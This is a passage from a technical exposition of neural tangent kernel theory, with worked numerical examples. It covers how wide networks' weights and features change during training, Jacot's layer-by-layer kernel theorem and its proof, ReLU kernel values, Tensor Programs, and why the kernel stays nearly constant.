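### The product of two layers' changes

The remaining sum in the formula for Δf contains the products ΔaᵢΔzᵢ. Substituting the two changes gives η²(f − y)²aᵢzᵢ/n for each product, and therefore

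(1/√n) Σ ΔaᵢΔzᵢ = (η²(f − y)²/n) · (1/√n) Σ aᵢzᵢ = η²(f − y)²f/n,

where f is the output before the step. The term is of order η²/n. It is exactly zero in the running example, where f starts at 0, but a typical network starts somewhere else. With an initial output of −0.7, the error is −1.7 and the product term is about −0.02/n. At n = 100 that is −0.0002, compared with a first-order change of 0.17.

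Each product in this term has the sign of aᵢ, so most of the products cancel. For the two neurons with output weights 2 and −2, the products contribute +0.00000002 and −0.00000002. Yang and Hu give only an upper bound of order 1/√n for the term, which is enough for their argument and holds even if all the products have the same sign.

ReLU's kink at zero adds a different kind of correction. The step lowers the input weight of any active neuron with a negative output weight, which can switch the neuron off if it was barely active. Its activation then stops at 0 instead of falling as far as its derivative predicts. In the first step, this happens to about 1.6 out of 10,000 neurons on average and lowers the change in output by about η²/(2π√n), or 0.000016 at that width. This correction is larger than the product term but also vanishes as n grows. The curvature of a smooth activation function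 adds only a correction of order η²/n in this network.

Without these corrections, the change in output is the sum of each parameter's change times the output's initial derivative with respect to that parameter. This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its parameters. It is proportional to the learning rate η, so doubling η doubles the change in output. This is the first sign that training becomes linear in the limit. Yang and Hu explain that this holds even with a curved activation function such as tanh, because a preactivation that moves by only 1/√n stays on a nearly straight stretch of the curve. The network is linear in the changes to its parameters but usually not in its inputs, as Lee and colleagues point out.

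Corrections that are small in one step may not stay small over many steps, because they also contain the square of the error, which can grow if the learning rate is too high. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) finds that a linear model trained with squared loss diverges above the critical learning rate 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the curvature of the loss at initialization. For a wide network in the running example, λ₀ is about 1, so the critical rate is about 2 and η = 0.1 is far below it.

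At η = 3, the linear rule would multiply the error by −2 at every step. With n = 10,000, the error and the output would both reach order √n = 100 after about seven steps. The product term η²(f − y)²f/n would then be as large as the first-order change, and the linear description would fail. The number of steps before this happens grows only logarithmically with n. According to *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, real networks can still train at such rates by moving to a region where the loss has lower curvature, which the linear model cannot do because its curvature never changes. For ReLU networks, the paper conjectures a maximum rate of about 12/λ₀, six times the linear limit, and confirms it in many cases.

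### Small movement does not mean little learning

Training a wide network under the NTK parameterization changes each weight only a little, and it changes the whole parameter vector only a little relative to its norm. People often say that the weights "hardly move", which is true in both of these senses but false if it means that the network learns little.

Each individual weight barely moves, except the output bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that each unit also contributes little to the output, so moving any single one has little effect on the function. In the running example, returning one neuron to its initial weights after the first step would undo about 0.1/n of the change.

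The claim about the whole list is correct only in relative terms. The 2n parameters of the running example form a vector with an initial length of about √(2n), which is 14 at n = 100 and 141 at n = 10,000. The first step moves this vector about 0.1 at both widths, so the relative movement falls from 0.7 percent to 0.07 percent. Lee and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting point stays of order 1 throughout training under the squared loss, provided the learning rate is below a threshold and the limiting tangent kernel satisfies a condition on the training data. In deep networks, the hidden weights form a vector of length about n that also moves a distance of order 1, so their relative movement is of order 1/n. Lee and colleagues also observed this rate in experiments.

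Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 is enough to change the output by 0.1 because the step exactly follows the gradient of the output. This gradient has length about 1 in the running example. A step of the same length in a random direction would typically change the output by only 0.07/√n, or 0.0007 at n = 10,000, because most directions in a wide network's weight space leave the output almost unchanged.

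The network still learns as much as a narrower one, since the first step removes a tenth of the error at every width. If the derivatives kept their initial values, the weight vector would have to move a total distance of 1 to remove all of the error, and each weight would move by about 0.7/√n. At n = 10,000, this is 0.007 for a weight of typical size 1. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* notes more generally that very wide networks can reach a global minimum of the loss with their parameters still very close to the initial values.

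### How the output can change while the features do not

The activations of the last hidden layer are often called the network's features, because the output layer bases its prediction on them. Jacot and colleagues call it "somewhat counterintuitive" that each activation changes less as the width grows, since people generally assume that hidden layers are there to learn good representations of the data. They explain that the small changes are still large enough in combination for the lower layers to learn. In the limit, training a lower layer can change the output without changing any individual activation in the layers above.

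In the running example, the vector of n activations moves a distance of about 0.07 in the first step, whatever the width. Its length is about 7 at n = 100 and 71 at n = 10,000, so the relative change shrinks as the width grows. The movement still affects the output because gradient descent changes each active neuron's activation in proportion to its output weight, Δzᵢ = 0.1aᵢ/√n. The output layer multiplies this change by aᵢ/√n, and the resulting terms, 0.1aᵢ²/n, are all positive, so they add up instead of cancelling. Yang and Hu also attribute the change in output to the squares of the initial output weights.

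The change in activations would barely affect the output if the output layer had different weights. Suppose new weights bᵢ, drawn independently from N(0,1), replace the aᵢ after the step. The change in activations then shifts the new output by (0.1/n) Σ aᵢbᵢ, summed over the active neurons. This shift is random, with a typical size of 0.07/√n.

Yang and Hu conclude that, in the limit, the earlier training also makes no difference if someone discards the output layer and trains a new one on the same hidden layers. What the new layer can learn depends on the activations only through the feature kernel, which is the average over neurons of the product of each neuron's activations on two inputs. They show that this kernel keeps its initial value in the limit. In the running example, its value at x = 1 is about 0.5, and the first step raises it by only 0.005/n.

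St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the common reading that networks in this regime learn no features. In experiments with wide ReLU networks, they found that the change in each neuron vanishes as width grows, but the length of the vector of all these changes does not. They also prove that the last hidden layer's activations change during training, and they consider the division into "lazy" and "feature learning" networks too simple.

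The measurements by St-Arnaud and colleagues are compatible with Yang and Hu's theorem because the two measure change differently. Yang and Hu count a change as feature learning only if the typical activation changes by order 1, which requires the whole vector of n activations to move a distance of order √n. St-Arnaud and colleagues describe the whole vector moving a distance of order 1. That is enough to change the prediction of the output layer it was trained with, but too little to change the feature kernel that a new output layer would be trained on.

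## The tangent kernel and its value at infinite width

The sum of squared derivatives measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at that input. The tangent kernel extends this sum to pairs of different inputs. It includes contributions from every layer, and the feature kernel is the part that comes from the output weights.

### From the chain rule to the kernel

Let the training set consist of inputs xₖ with targets yₖ, and let the loss be the sum of ½(f(xₖ) − yₖ)². Under gradient flow, each parameter ω moves at the rate

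dω/dt = −η Σₖ (f(xₖ) − yₖ) ∂f(xₖ)/∂ω.

By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all parameters, of ∂f(x)/∂ω times dω/dt. Substituting the first equation and swapping the order of the two sums gives

df(x)/dt = −η Σₖ Θ(x, xₖ)(f(xₖ) − yₖ),

where Θ(x, x′) is the sum, over all parameters ω, of (∂f(x)/∂ω)(∂f(x′)/∂ω).

The function Θ is the tangent kernel. Each training point moves the output at x by its error times Θ(x, xₖ), whether or not x is in the training set. If Θ(x, xₖ) is positive, correcting an output that is too low at xₖ also raises the output at x. If it is negative, the same correction lowers the output at x, and if it is zero, the output at x does not change. The running example has a single training point, so fitting it depends only on Θ(1, 1), which is about 1 in a wide network.

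In *Kernels, Data & Physics*, Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) derive the same equation for a general loss rather than only the squared loss, with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output in place of the error. For ordinary gradient descent, the equation gives the change in one step to first order in η.

This derivation assumes only that the model's output is differentiable in its parameters, so it does not depend on neurons, layers or width. For the model f(x) = ωx, the kernel is xx′, which never changes. For f(x) = ω₁ω₂x, it is (ω₁² + ω₂²)xx′, which changes with the parameters. If both parameters start at 0.5 and the model is trained to output 1 at x = 1, both end at 1, and Θ(1, 1) rises from 0.5 to 2. The error therefore shrinks four times as fast, relative to its size, at the end of training as at the start.

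Neural networks of finite width behave like the model with two parameters. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) calls their tangent kernel "an unwieldy object" because it depends on every parameter, changes during training and is random, since the initial weights are random. The equation for df(x)/dt is still exact, but it is of little use for prediction if the kernel isn't known in advance. The NTK parameterization makes the kernel's initial value predictable.

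### An average over neurons instead of a sum

Take the running example with d inputs and a general activation function, f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), where each wᵢ is now a list of d independent draws from N(0,1). Every derivative of the output carries a factor of 1/√n, so every product of two derivatives carries 1/n:

Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ [φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x)φ′(wᵢ·x′) (x·x′)].

The part without aᵢ² comes from the output weights and the part with aᵢ² from the input weights. Each neuron contributes one term in square brackets. These terms are independent draws from one distribution, so their average approaches the distribution's mean as n grows. Golikov and colleagues use this law-of-large-numbers argument to show that the initial kernel converges with probability one to a value that does not depend on the random draw of the weights.

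In the running example at x = 1, a neuron's term is wᵢ² + aᵢ² if the neuron is active and zero otherwise. The term has mean 1 and standard deviation √3, so the kernel of a random network typically differs from 1 by about 1.7/√n. This causes the 17 percent variation in the first training step at n = 100.

Under the standard parameterization, the output weights' contribution to the kernel is a sum without the factor 1/n, so the kernel grows in proportion to n. This growth causes the blow-up at a fixed learning rate.

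Jacot and colleagues introduce the averaging with a simpler model, a sum of P fixed random functions, each multiplied by a trainable number and by 1/√P. The derivative with respect to one trainable number is 1/√P times its random function, so the tangent kernel is an average of P products, each of one random function's values at the two inputs. The kernel converges as P grows, and it stays constant during training because the model is linear in its parameters. In a neural network, the derivatives depend on the parameters. With more than one hidden layer, the terms of the average are also not independent, and a proof must use the law of large numbers more than once.

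### Jacot's theorem for deep networks

Theorem 1 in Jacot and colleagues' paper gives a layer-by-layer formula for the limiting kernel of a fully connected network of any depth. The formula uses two averages over Gaussian variables. The activation function must be Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded, as ReLU's is.

Let Kₗ(x, x′) be the covariance of a preactivation in layer ℓ at the inputs x and x′, over random initial weights, in the limit of infinite width. The output counts as the preactivation of the last layer. With β as the constant in front of the biases, the covariance starts at

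K₁(x, x′) = x·x′/d + β²

and continues with

Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E[φ(u)φ(v)] + β²,

where u and v are Gaussian variables with mean zero. Their variances are Kₗ(x, x) and Kₗ(x′, x′), and their covariance is Kₗ(x, x′). The same u and v also determine the average product of slopes, Dₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E[φ′(u)φ′(v)]. The tangent kernel then follows from

Θ₁ = K₁ and Θₗ₊₁ = Θₗ Dₗ₊₁ + Kₗ₊₁.

According to the theorem, the tangent kernel of a random network with L layers of weights converges in probability to Θ_L, meaning that the chance that it differs from Θ_L by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. The limit depends only on the activation function, the depth and the scale of the initial parameters. If the network has several outputs, each has the kernel Θ_L, and the kernel between two different outputs is zero. Correcting one output therefore leaves the others unchanged in the limit, although they share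 all the hidden layers.

In the recursion, the term Kₗ₊₁ is the effect of changing the last layer's weights and bias while the layers below stay fixed. The term Θₗ Dₗ₊₁ is the effect of changing the layers below while the last layer stays fixed. In this product, Θₗ measures how a step moves the last hidden layer's preactivations, and Dₗ₊₁ measures how much of that movement passes through the activation function and reaches the output.

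The deeper version of the running example, with two hidden layers of ReLU neurons, shows how the terms add up at x = 1. Without biases, K₁ = 1. ReLU halves the mean square at each layer, so K₂ = ½ and K₃ = ¼. Half the neurons are active, so D₂ = D₃ = ½. The recursion gives Θ₂ = 1·½ + ½ = 1 and Θ₃ = 1·½ + ¼ = ¾. The output layer and the two layers below it each contribute ¼ to Θ₃. Multiplying Θ₃ by the learning rate of 0.1 gives 0.075, the same first step found earlier by counting weights.

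The scale of the initial weights determines how the kernel changes with depth. With σ_w = 1, as here, Θ_L(1, 1) equals L/2^(L−1), which falls to about 0.02 at ten layers. Lee and colleagues state the recursion for general σ_w, with both Gaussian averages multiplied by σ_w². With σ_w² = 2 in every layer after the first, the signal stays the same size, each layer contributes 1, and Θ_L(1, 1) = L. A deeper network then learns faster at the same learning rate, but its largest stable rate is smaller.

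### How the proof works

The proof is by induction on the number of layers. With no hidden layer, the output is (1/√d) Σ ωⱼxⱼ + βb, and its derivatives with respect to ωⱼ and b are xⱼ/√d and β. Multiplying each derivative at x by the same derivative at x′ and summing gives Θ₁ = x·x′/d + β² for any parameter values, without taking a limit.

For the induction step, Jacot and colleagues treat the last hidden layer's n preactivations as the outputs of a smaller network with ℓ layers. The theorem holds for that network by the induction hypothesis, and the full network adds only an activation function and one more layer of weights aᵢ. They also use the deep version of Neal's result, under which the preactivations hᵢ become independent Gaussian variables with covariance Kₗ. They prove this by the same kind of induction.

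The last layer's weights contribute (1/n) Σ φ(hᵢ(x))φ(hᵢ(x′)) to the tangent kernel, and its bias contributes β². Since the hᵢ are independent in the limit, the average converges to E[φ(u)φ(v)], and the two contributions sum to Kₗ₊₁.

A parameter ω in a lower layer affects the output through every hᵢ, so its derivative is (1/√n) Σ aᵢ φ′(hᵢ) ∂hᵢ/∂ω. Multiplying two such derivatives and adding over all lower parameters gives a sum over pairs of neurons:

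(1/n) Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼ φ′(hᵢ(x)) φ′(hⱼ(x′)) Θᵢⱼ(x, x′),

where Θᵢⱼ is the smaller network's kernel between its outputs i and j. By the induction hypothesis, Θᵢⱼ goes to zero for two different neurons and to Θₗ when i = j. Only n of the n² pairs remain, and their average converges to Θₗ Dₗ₊₁, because aᵢ² averages 1. Adding the last layer's part completes the recursion.

Jacot and colleagues' theorem sends the widths to infinity one after another, starting with the first hidden layer, because of the step that discards the other pairs. When the last hidden layer is widened, the layers below are already infinitely wide, so the kernel between different neurons is exactly zero. If all layers have the same finite width n, each of those kernels is typically of order 1/√n, and there are about n² of them. Their sum divided by n is of order 1/√n if their signs are random, so it vanishes as n grows, but it would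 be of order √n if their signs were aligned. A proof for layers that widen together has to rule out such alignment.

Jacot and colleagues chose the sequential limit because it makes the proofs much simpler, and they expected the result to hold whenever the narrowest hidden layer grows without bound. But real networks usually have hidden layers of similar width, and a sequential limit does not show how wide each layer must be relative to the next.

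### The ReLU kernel in numbers

For ReLU, both Gaussian averages have exact formulas. For a network with one hidden layer, no biases and inputs of length 1, the kernel depends only on the angle α between x and x′. The input weights here are drawn from N(0,1), with no constant in front of the first layer. Adding the constant 1/√d gives the same kernel for inputs of length √d.

A neuron's preactivations at x and x′ depend only on the projection of its weight vector onto the plane spanned by x and x′, and the direction of that projection is uniformly random. The neuron is active at x if this direction is within 90 degrees of x, and at x′ if it is within 90 degrees of x′. Each condition defines a half-plane, and the two half-planes overlap in a wedge of angle π − α, where α is the angle between x and x′. The probability that a neuron is active at both inputs is therefore (π − α)/2π.

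If the part in the plane has length r and makes an angle ψ with x, the two activations inside the wedge are r cos ψ and r cos(ψ − α). The average of r² is 2. Averaging the product over all directions therefore gives 1/π times the integral of cos ψ cos(ψ − α) across the wedge, which equals [sin α + (π − α) cos α]/2π. This is the output layer's part of the kernel. The input layer's part is the probability of joint activity times x·x′ = cos α. Together they give

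Θ(α) = [sin α + 2(π − α) cos α]/2π.

| Angle | Share of neurons active at both inputs | Output layer's part | Input layer's part | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 60° | 1/3 | 0.304 | 0.167 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 1/4 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |
| 120° | 1/6 | 0.054 | −0.083 | −0.029 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For inputs of other lengths, each value is multiplied by the product of the two inputs' lengths. Cagnetta and colleagues include He's factor of 2 in the output layer, which doubles the kernel without changing the ratios between its values.

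These ratios describe how the network generalizes from a single example. If a step raises the output at x by 0.1, it raises the output by 0.047 at an input 60 degrees away and by 0.016 at one 90 degrees away. The output at the opposite input doesn't change, because no neuron is active at both inputs. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel keeps its initial value during training because each weight barely moves. The same ratios therefore apply throughout training, and raising the output at x by 1 in total raises it by 0.471 at an input 60 degrees away.

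The kernel is slightly negative between about 113 and 180 degrees, with a minimum of −0.07 near 143 degrees. A step that raises the output at x therefore slightly lowers it at inputs in this range. This happens because the step moves the input weight vector of an active neuron with a positive output weight toward x, which reduces the neuron's preactivation at any input more than 90 degrees from x.

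With two training points, the kernel also determines which targets are easy to learn. Suppose the points are 60 degrees apart and both outputs start at 0. If both targets are 1, fitting each point also moves the other's output toward its target, and the first step raises each output by 0.1 × (1 + 0.471) = 0.147. If the targets are 1 and −1, the two effects partly cancel, and each output moves by only 0.053. At 10 degrees, where the kernel is 0.958, the network can still separate the two inputs, but it learns opposite targets about 46 times more slowly than equal ones.

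This network cannot fit some targets. One example is six training points spaced 60 degrees apart around a circle, with targets alternating between 1 and −1. When all outputs are 0, the rate of change of the first output is proportional to 1 − 2(0.471) + 2(−0.029) − 0, which is exactly zero before rounding. The same holds for the other outputs, so training never changes them. This happens because the network has no biases. Since ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) equals h, f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x whatever the weights are, and no linear function matches the differences these targets require.

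Adding biases removes the obstacle. Jacot and colleagues prove that the limiting kernel is positive definite for inputs of length 1 if the network has β > 0, at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation function. Nonzero errors on any set of distinct training points then always change the outputs. The theorem does not cover the six-point example, which violates the condition β > 0.

A second hidden layer without biases also changes the kernel at opposite inputs. The recursion gives Θ₃ = 0.75 for inputs 0 degrees apart, 0.338 at 60, 0.171 at 90 and 0.080 at 180, or 1, 0.45, 0.23 and 0.11 relative to the value at 0 degrees. Opposite inputs still activate different neurons in the first hidden layer, but some neurons in the second are active at both, so training their output weights on x also raises the output at −x.

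### Two kernels: initial outputs and learning

The infinite-width network has two kernels that are easy to confuse. The covariance K_L describes the random outputs before training and is the kernel of the Gaussian process that Neal discovered. If K_L(x, x′) is large, random networks with a high output at x also tend to have a high output at x′. The tangent kernel Θ_L describes how training on x changes the output at x′. In the running example, K₂(1, 1) = ½ is the variance of the initial output, and Θ₂(1, 1) = 1 determines the speed of learning.

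In the recursion, K_L is the last layer's term in Θ_L, so it is also the tangent kernel of a network that trains only its last layer. In the table above, this term is K₂, the output layer's part. Training only the output layer would spread the effect of each example more widely than training every layer, because at 60 degrees K₂ is still 0.61 of its value at 0 degrees, compared with 0.47 for the full tangent kernel. K₂ is also never negative, because ReLU activations are never negative.

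Lee and colleagues show that this difference affects the probabilistic meaning of a trained network. If only the last layer trains, the network is exactly linear in its trainable parameters. When such a network is infinitely wide and fully trained under the squared loss, its distribution over random initializations is the Bayesian posterior, which is the initial Gaussian process conditioned on the training data. Each training run from a random start therefore produces one sample from the posterior.

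When gradient descent trains all layers, the outputs still have a Gaussian distribution, but Lee and colleagues find that it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. For example, suppose a one-hidden-layer ReLU network learns the target 1 at a single input. At an input 60 degrees away, the posterior under the prior defined by the network's initial weights has mean 0.61 and standard deviation 0.56, whereas training all layers gives mean 0.47 and standard deviation 0.57.

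Lee and colleagues note a possible exception when the two kernels differ only by a constant factor. They do if the activation function is the identity and there are no biases. Each K is then x·x′/d and each D is 1, so Θ_L is L times K_L. Training all the layers gives the same final distribution as training only the last one, but converges L times as fast.

### Beyond fully connected networks

Jacot's theorem covers only fully connected networks, and its induction relies on each layer having independent weights. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, doesn't meet this requirement because it reuses the same weight matrix at every step. Even in a fully connected network, the gradient calculation uses the transposes of the weight matrices used to compute the output. Informal calculations often treat a matrix and its transpose as independent. This shortcut is correct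 under a condition that most common networks satisfy, but can give wrong answers otherwise.

Greg Yang developed Tensor Programs, a general method for handling these dependencies. As Golikov and colleagues present it, a tensor program starts from random Gaussian matrices and vectors and builds new vectors with a few operations. It can transpose a matrix, multiply a vector by a matrix and by 1/√n, add vectors, or apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate. These operations are enough to express the output and the gradient of recurrent networks, residual networks and transformers.

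Yang's "master theorem" shows that an average over the n coordinates of such vectors converges with probability one to an expectation over Gaussian variables, if the functions involved grow no faster than polynomials. Recursive rules give the means and covariances of these Gaussian variables. The tangent kernel of a tensor program is an average of this kind, so it also has a limit. All the matrices in this version are n by n, so the layers widen together rather than one after another.

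In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, width is the number of channels, or filters per layer. The recursion keeps its form but has to include covariances between positions as well as between images. For a pair of CIFAR-10 images with 1,024 positions each, it can require about a million covariances per layer.

Attention layers need a further condition. They let each element of a sequence draw on the others by computing a score for each pair of elements and using the scores as weights in an average. Golikov and colleagues explain that with the usual 1/√n scaling, these scores remain random however wide the layer is. Because the sequence length is fixed, there are too few scores for the randomness to average out, so the output of a single attention unit, or head, does not become Gaussian. Hron and colleagues solved this in 2020 by letting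 the number of heads grow with the width.

A limit can also exist without a usable formula. For example, max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each region of an image, has no known closed form for its Gaussian averages. Researchers can instead estimate the kernel by averaging the tangent kernels of several randomly initialized finite networks. The estimate improves with more networks, which suggests that most of the error comes from random variation rather than a systematic effect of finite width. One network may not be enough. Golikov and colleagues cite a large drop in accuracy when a kernel estimated from a single convolutional network with 512 channels replaced the exact one.

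Yang's 2020 result applied only to the kernel at initialization. *Tensor Programs IIb* (Yang and Littwin, 2021) extended it to training and proved that the same broad class of networks, in the NTK parameterization, follows gradient descent with the infinite-width kernel.

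## Why the kernel stays fixed during training

Predicting training from the equation for df(x)/dt requires the tangent kernel at every time t, but the layer-by-layer formula gives only its initial value. In a wide enough network under the NTK parameterization, the initial value is sufficient because the kernel hardly changes during training. The argument for this looks circular at first, because the kernel stays nearly constant if the parameters stay near their initial values, the parameters stay there if the error shrinks fast enough, and the error shrinks fast enough if the kernel stays nearly constant.

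### From small movements to a nearly constant kernel

Let ω(t) be the vector of all trainable parameters at time t, and let r(t) be the vector of errors f(xₖ) − yₖ on the training points. The matrix J contains the derivatives of the outputs, with one row per training point and one column per parameter. The tangent kernel's values on all pairs of training points form the square matrix Θ = JJᵀ. An eigenvector of Θ is a pattern of errors that Θ only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. For the two training points 60 degrees apart, equal errors have the eigenvalue 1.471 and opposite errors have the eigenvalue 0.529. Let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Θ in the infinite-width limit, and suppose for now that λ_min is positive.

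If the parameters stay within a fixed distance of their starting point, the derivatives change by an amount of order 1/√n:

‖J(t) − J(0)‖ ≤ (K/√n) ‖ω(t) − ω(0)‖,

where the bars denote length and K does not depend on the width. This is a Lipschitz bound on the derivatives. In the running example, the output's derivatives with respect to an active neuron's aᵢ and wᵢ are wᵢ/√n and aᵢ/√n. Changing either weight by some amount changes the other's derivative by 1/√n times that amount, so the bound holds with K = 1 as long as no neuron switches on or off.

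Lee and colleagues prove the Lipschitz bound for deep networks in the standard parameterization. Their printed version for the NTK parameterization omits a factor of 1/√n that the rest of the proof needs, but converting the parameters restores it. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) state a corresponding bound of order 1/√n times a power of log n on the network's second derivatives.

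The kernel is a product of two copies of J. If K is also large enough to bound the size of J itself, the kernel changes by at most

‖Θ(t) − Θ(0)‖ ≤ (2K²/√n) ‖ω(t) − ω(0)‖.

A nearly constant kernel makes the error shrink exponentially. Under gradient flow, dr/dt = −ηΘ(t)r. If the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(t) stays above λ_min/3, then

‖r(t)‖ ≤ ‖r(0)‖ e^(−ηλ_min t/3).

The remaining two thirds of λ_min leave room for the kernel's random deviation from its limit at initialization and for its drift during training.

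Finally, the shrinking error limits how far the parameters can move. Their speed is η‖Jᵀr‖, which is at most ηK‖r‖. Integrating this over all time gives a total distance of at most

D = 3K‖r(0)‖/λ_min.

The distance D does not depend on the learning rate, because a higher rate makes the parameters move faster but for a shorter time. D does not depend on the width either, which justifies the assumption that the parameters stay within a fixed distance of their starting point.

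The table applies these bounds to the running example at n = 10,000, with K, ‖r(0)‖ and λ_min all set to 1. It assumes that no neuron switches off.

| Quantity | General bound | Bound at n = 10,000 | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the parameters move | 3K‖r(0)‖/λ_min | 3 | 1 |
| Change in the derivatives | 3K²‖r(0)‖/(λ_min√n) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Change in the kernel | 6K³‖r(0)‖/(λ_min√n) | 0.06 | 0.0002 |

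In this network, the kernel changes far less than the general bound allows. Gradient flow keeps Θ² − 4f²/n constant, where Θ is the kernel at x = 1, so as the output f rises from 0 to 1, the kernel rises from 1 to √(1 + 4/n), an increase of about 2/n. The bound covers the worst case, in which the gradient changes along its own direction and gets longer. Here the change is initially perpendicular to the gradient, so the gradient's length stays almost the same.

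The relevant distance is the Euclidean distance the whole parameter vector moves. Limiting each weight's movement to a fixed amount, such as 0.1, is not enough. If every aᵢ and wᵢ in the running example rose by 0.1, the products of these changes alone would add about 0.005√n to the output, because about half the neurons are active. If the whole vector moves a distance of 1, these products can add at most 1/(2√n). In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) makes the general point that a limit on the Euclidean distance keeps the linear approximation's error to order 1/√n, but a limit on the largest single movement cannot guarantee this.

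### Following training up to the first failure

Each bound holds if the one before it does, but this reasoning is circular, so it does not prove any of them. Lee and colleagues avoid the circularity by considering the first time t₁ at which the parameters reach distance D from their starting point.

Suppose there is such a moment. Until t₁, the parameters are within the distance D, so in a wide enough network the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel stays above λ_min/3. The error therefore shrinks exponentially until t₁, and the distance at t₁ is at most

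D(1 − e^(−ηλ_min t₁/3)),

which is less than D. But t₁ was the moment when the distance equals D, so this is a contradiction. The parameters move continuously and cannot jump past D, so they never reach it, and all the bounds hold forever.

Gradient descent moves in jumps, so Lee and colleagues use induction over the steps instead. If the bounds hold up to one step, they also hold at the next. The argument requires the width to be at least

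(18K³R₀/λ_min²)²,

where R₀ is a bound on the initial error that holds with high probability. If K, R₀ and λ_min are all 1, this is 324. The network must also be wide enough for its initial kernel to be close to the limit.

Zhu used Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the definitions, to check the whole argument for networks with one hidden layer. The first submitted version assumed the bound on each neuron's movement, but the final version proves it by following training up to the first time a neuron would exceed the bound.

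### Two theorems about training

Jacot and colleagues gave the first proof that the kernel stays constant in the limit, in their Theorem 2. The theorem requires a Lipschitz activation function with a bounded second derivative, and it uses the same sequential limit as Theorem 1. It covers training up to any finite time T for which the integral of the training signal's size from 0 to T stays bounded as the network widens. The training signal is the direction in which training pushes the outputs. For the squared loss, this signal is the error, whose size never increases under gradient flow, so the integral stays bounded for every finite T. Under these conditions, the kernel converges in probability to its initial limit Θ_L, uniformly from time 0 to T.

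The signal can come from a second network instead of a loss on the network's own outputs. In generative adversarial networks, for example, one network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones.

The proof relies on Grönwall's inequality. If a quantity A grows at a rate of at most b(t)A, then by time t it has grown by at most a factor of e raised to the integral of b. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, Jacot and colleagues let A be the initial size of its activation and outgoing weights plus a bound on how far they have moved. The activation moves in proportion to the outgoing weights, and the weights move in proportion to the activation, so each can speed up the other. But both rates carry a factor of 1/√n. By Grönwall's inequality, A therefore grows by at most a factor of

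exp[(C/√n) × total training signal],

where C does not depend on the width. In the running example, C times the total signal is about 1 once we include the learning rate, so A grows by at most about 1 percent at n = 10,000. For deeper networks, the proof also has to show that the signal reaching the lower layers stays bounded. It does so by applying a nonlinear version of the same inequality to all layers at once.

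Theorem 2.1 of Lee and colleagues extends the result to infinite training time, with all hidden layers widening together. It applies to the squared loss and requires λ_min > 0, an activation function whose slope is bounded and Lipschitz, and a learning rate of

η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max).

With probability arbitrarily close to 1 over the initial weights, the kernel then stays within order 1/√n of its initial value throughout training. The network's output at any input of length at most 1 also stays within order 1/√n of the output of the linearized network, which is the first-order Taylor expansion of the original around its initial parameters. The linearized network's derivatives with respect to the parameters never change, so its kernel doesn't either.

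This limit depends only on the infinite-width kernel, not on the width. In the running example, both eigenvalues are 1, so the limit is η < 1. Under this condition, each step shrinks every error pattern by at least the same proportion as the pattern with the smallest eigenvalue.

Showing that the kernel is nearly constant does not quite finish the proof, because small differences between the network and its linearization could build up over a long run. Lee and colleagues use Grönwall's inequality again to rule this out. If σ is the largest change in the kernel, the difference on the training points at time t is at most of order

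ηtσ e^(−η(λ − σ)t) ‖r(0)‖,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel. The factor t represents the accumulation of differences, but the exponential decay eventually outweighs it. For example, if the kernel in the running example were 2 percent too large throughout training, the remaining error would be e^(−1.02ηt) instead of e^(−ηt). The two differ by at most about 0.007, when ηt is close to 1, and the difference then fades to zero.

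### The training curve in closed form

With a constant kernel and squared loss, the equation for the outputs is linear and has an exact solution. Let X be the list of training inputs and y the list of targets. After t steps of gradient descent, the outputs on the training points are

f_t(X) = y + (I − ηΘ)ᵗ (f₀(X) − y),

where I is the identity matrix. At any other input x, the output is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ [I − (I − ηΘ)ᵗ] (y − f₀(X)).

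For gradient flow, e^(−ηΘt) replaces (I − ηΘ)ᵗ in both formulas.

In the running example, Θ = 1 and f₀ = 0, so the output after t steps is 1 − 0.9ᵗ, which reaches 0.65 after ten steps and 0.99 after 44. In the version with inputs of length 1, the output at a test input 60 degrees from the training point is 0.471(1 − 0.9ᵗ). It reaches 0.31 after ten steps and approaches 0.471 as training continues.

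With more than one training point, the error at one point can affect how the error at another changes. For example, two points 60 degrees apart might have targets 1 and 0 and outputs that both start at 0. The initial errors are then an equal mixture of two patterns. In one, the errors at the two points are equal, and this pattern shrinks by about 15 percent per step. In the other, the errors are opposite, and this pattern shrinks by about 5 percent per step. After ten steps, the first output is 0.61 and the second is 0.19, although the second started at its target. Training on the first point raised both outputs, and the difference between them takes longer to correct than the error they share.

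Error patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first during training, and patterns with small eigenvalues often consist mostly of noise. Jacot and colleagues see this difference in speed as a reason to stop training early, because doing so can avoid fitting the noise.

If training continues to the end, the output becomes

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

When f₀ = 0, this is kernel regression without regularization, a standard method that predicts by weighting the training targets according to the kernel. It can replace training for small datasets. Golikov and colleagues considered the direct calculation feasible for up to about 10,000 training points, because the time to invert Θ grows with the cube of the number of points.

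### Gaussian outputs without a Bayesian posterior

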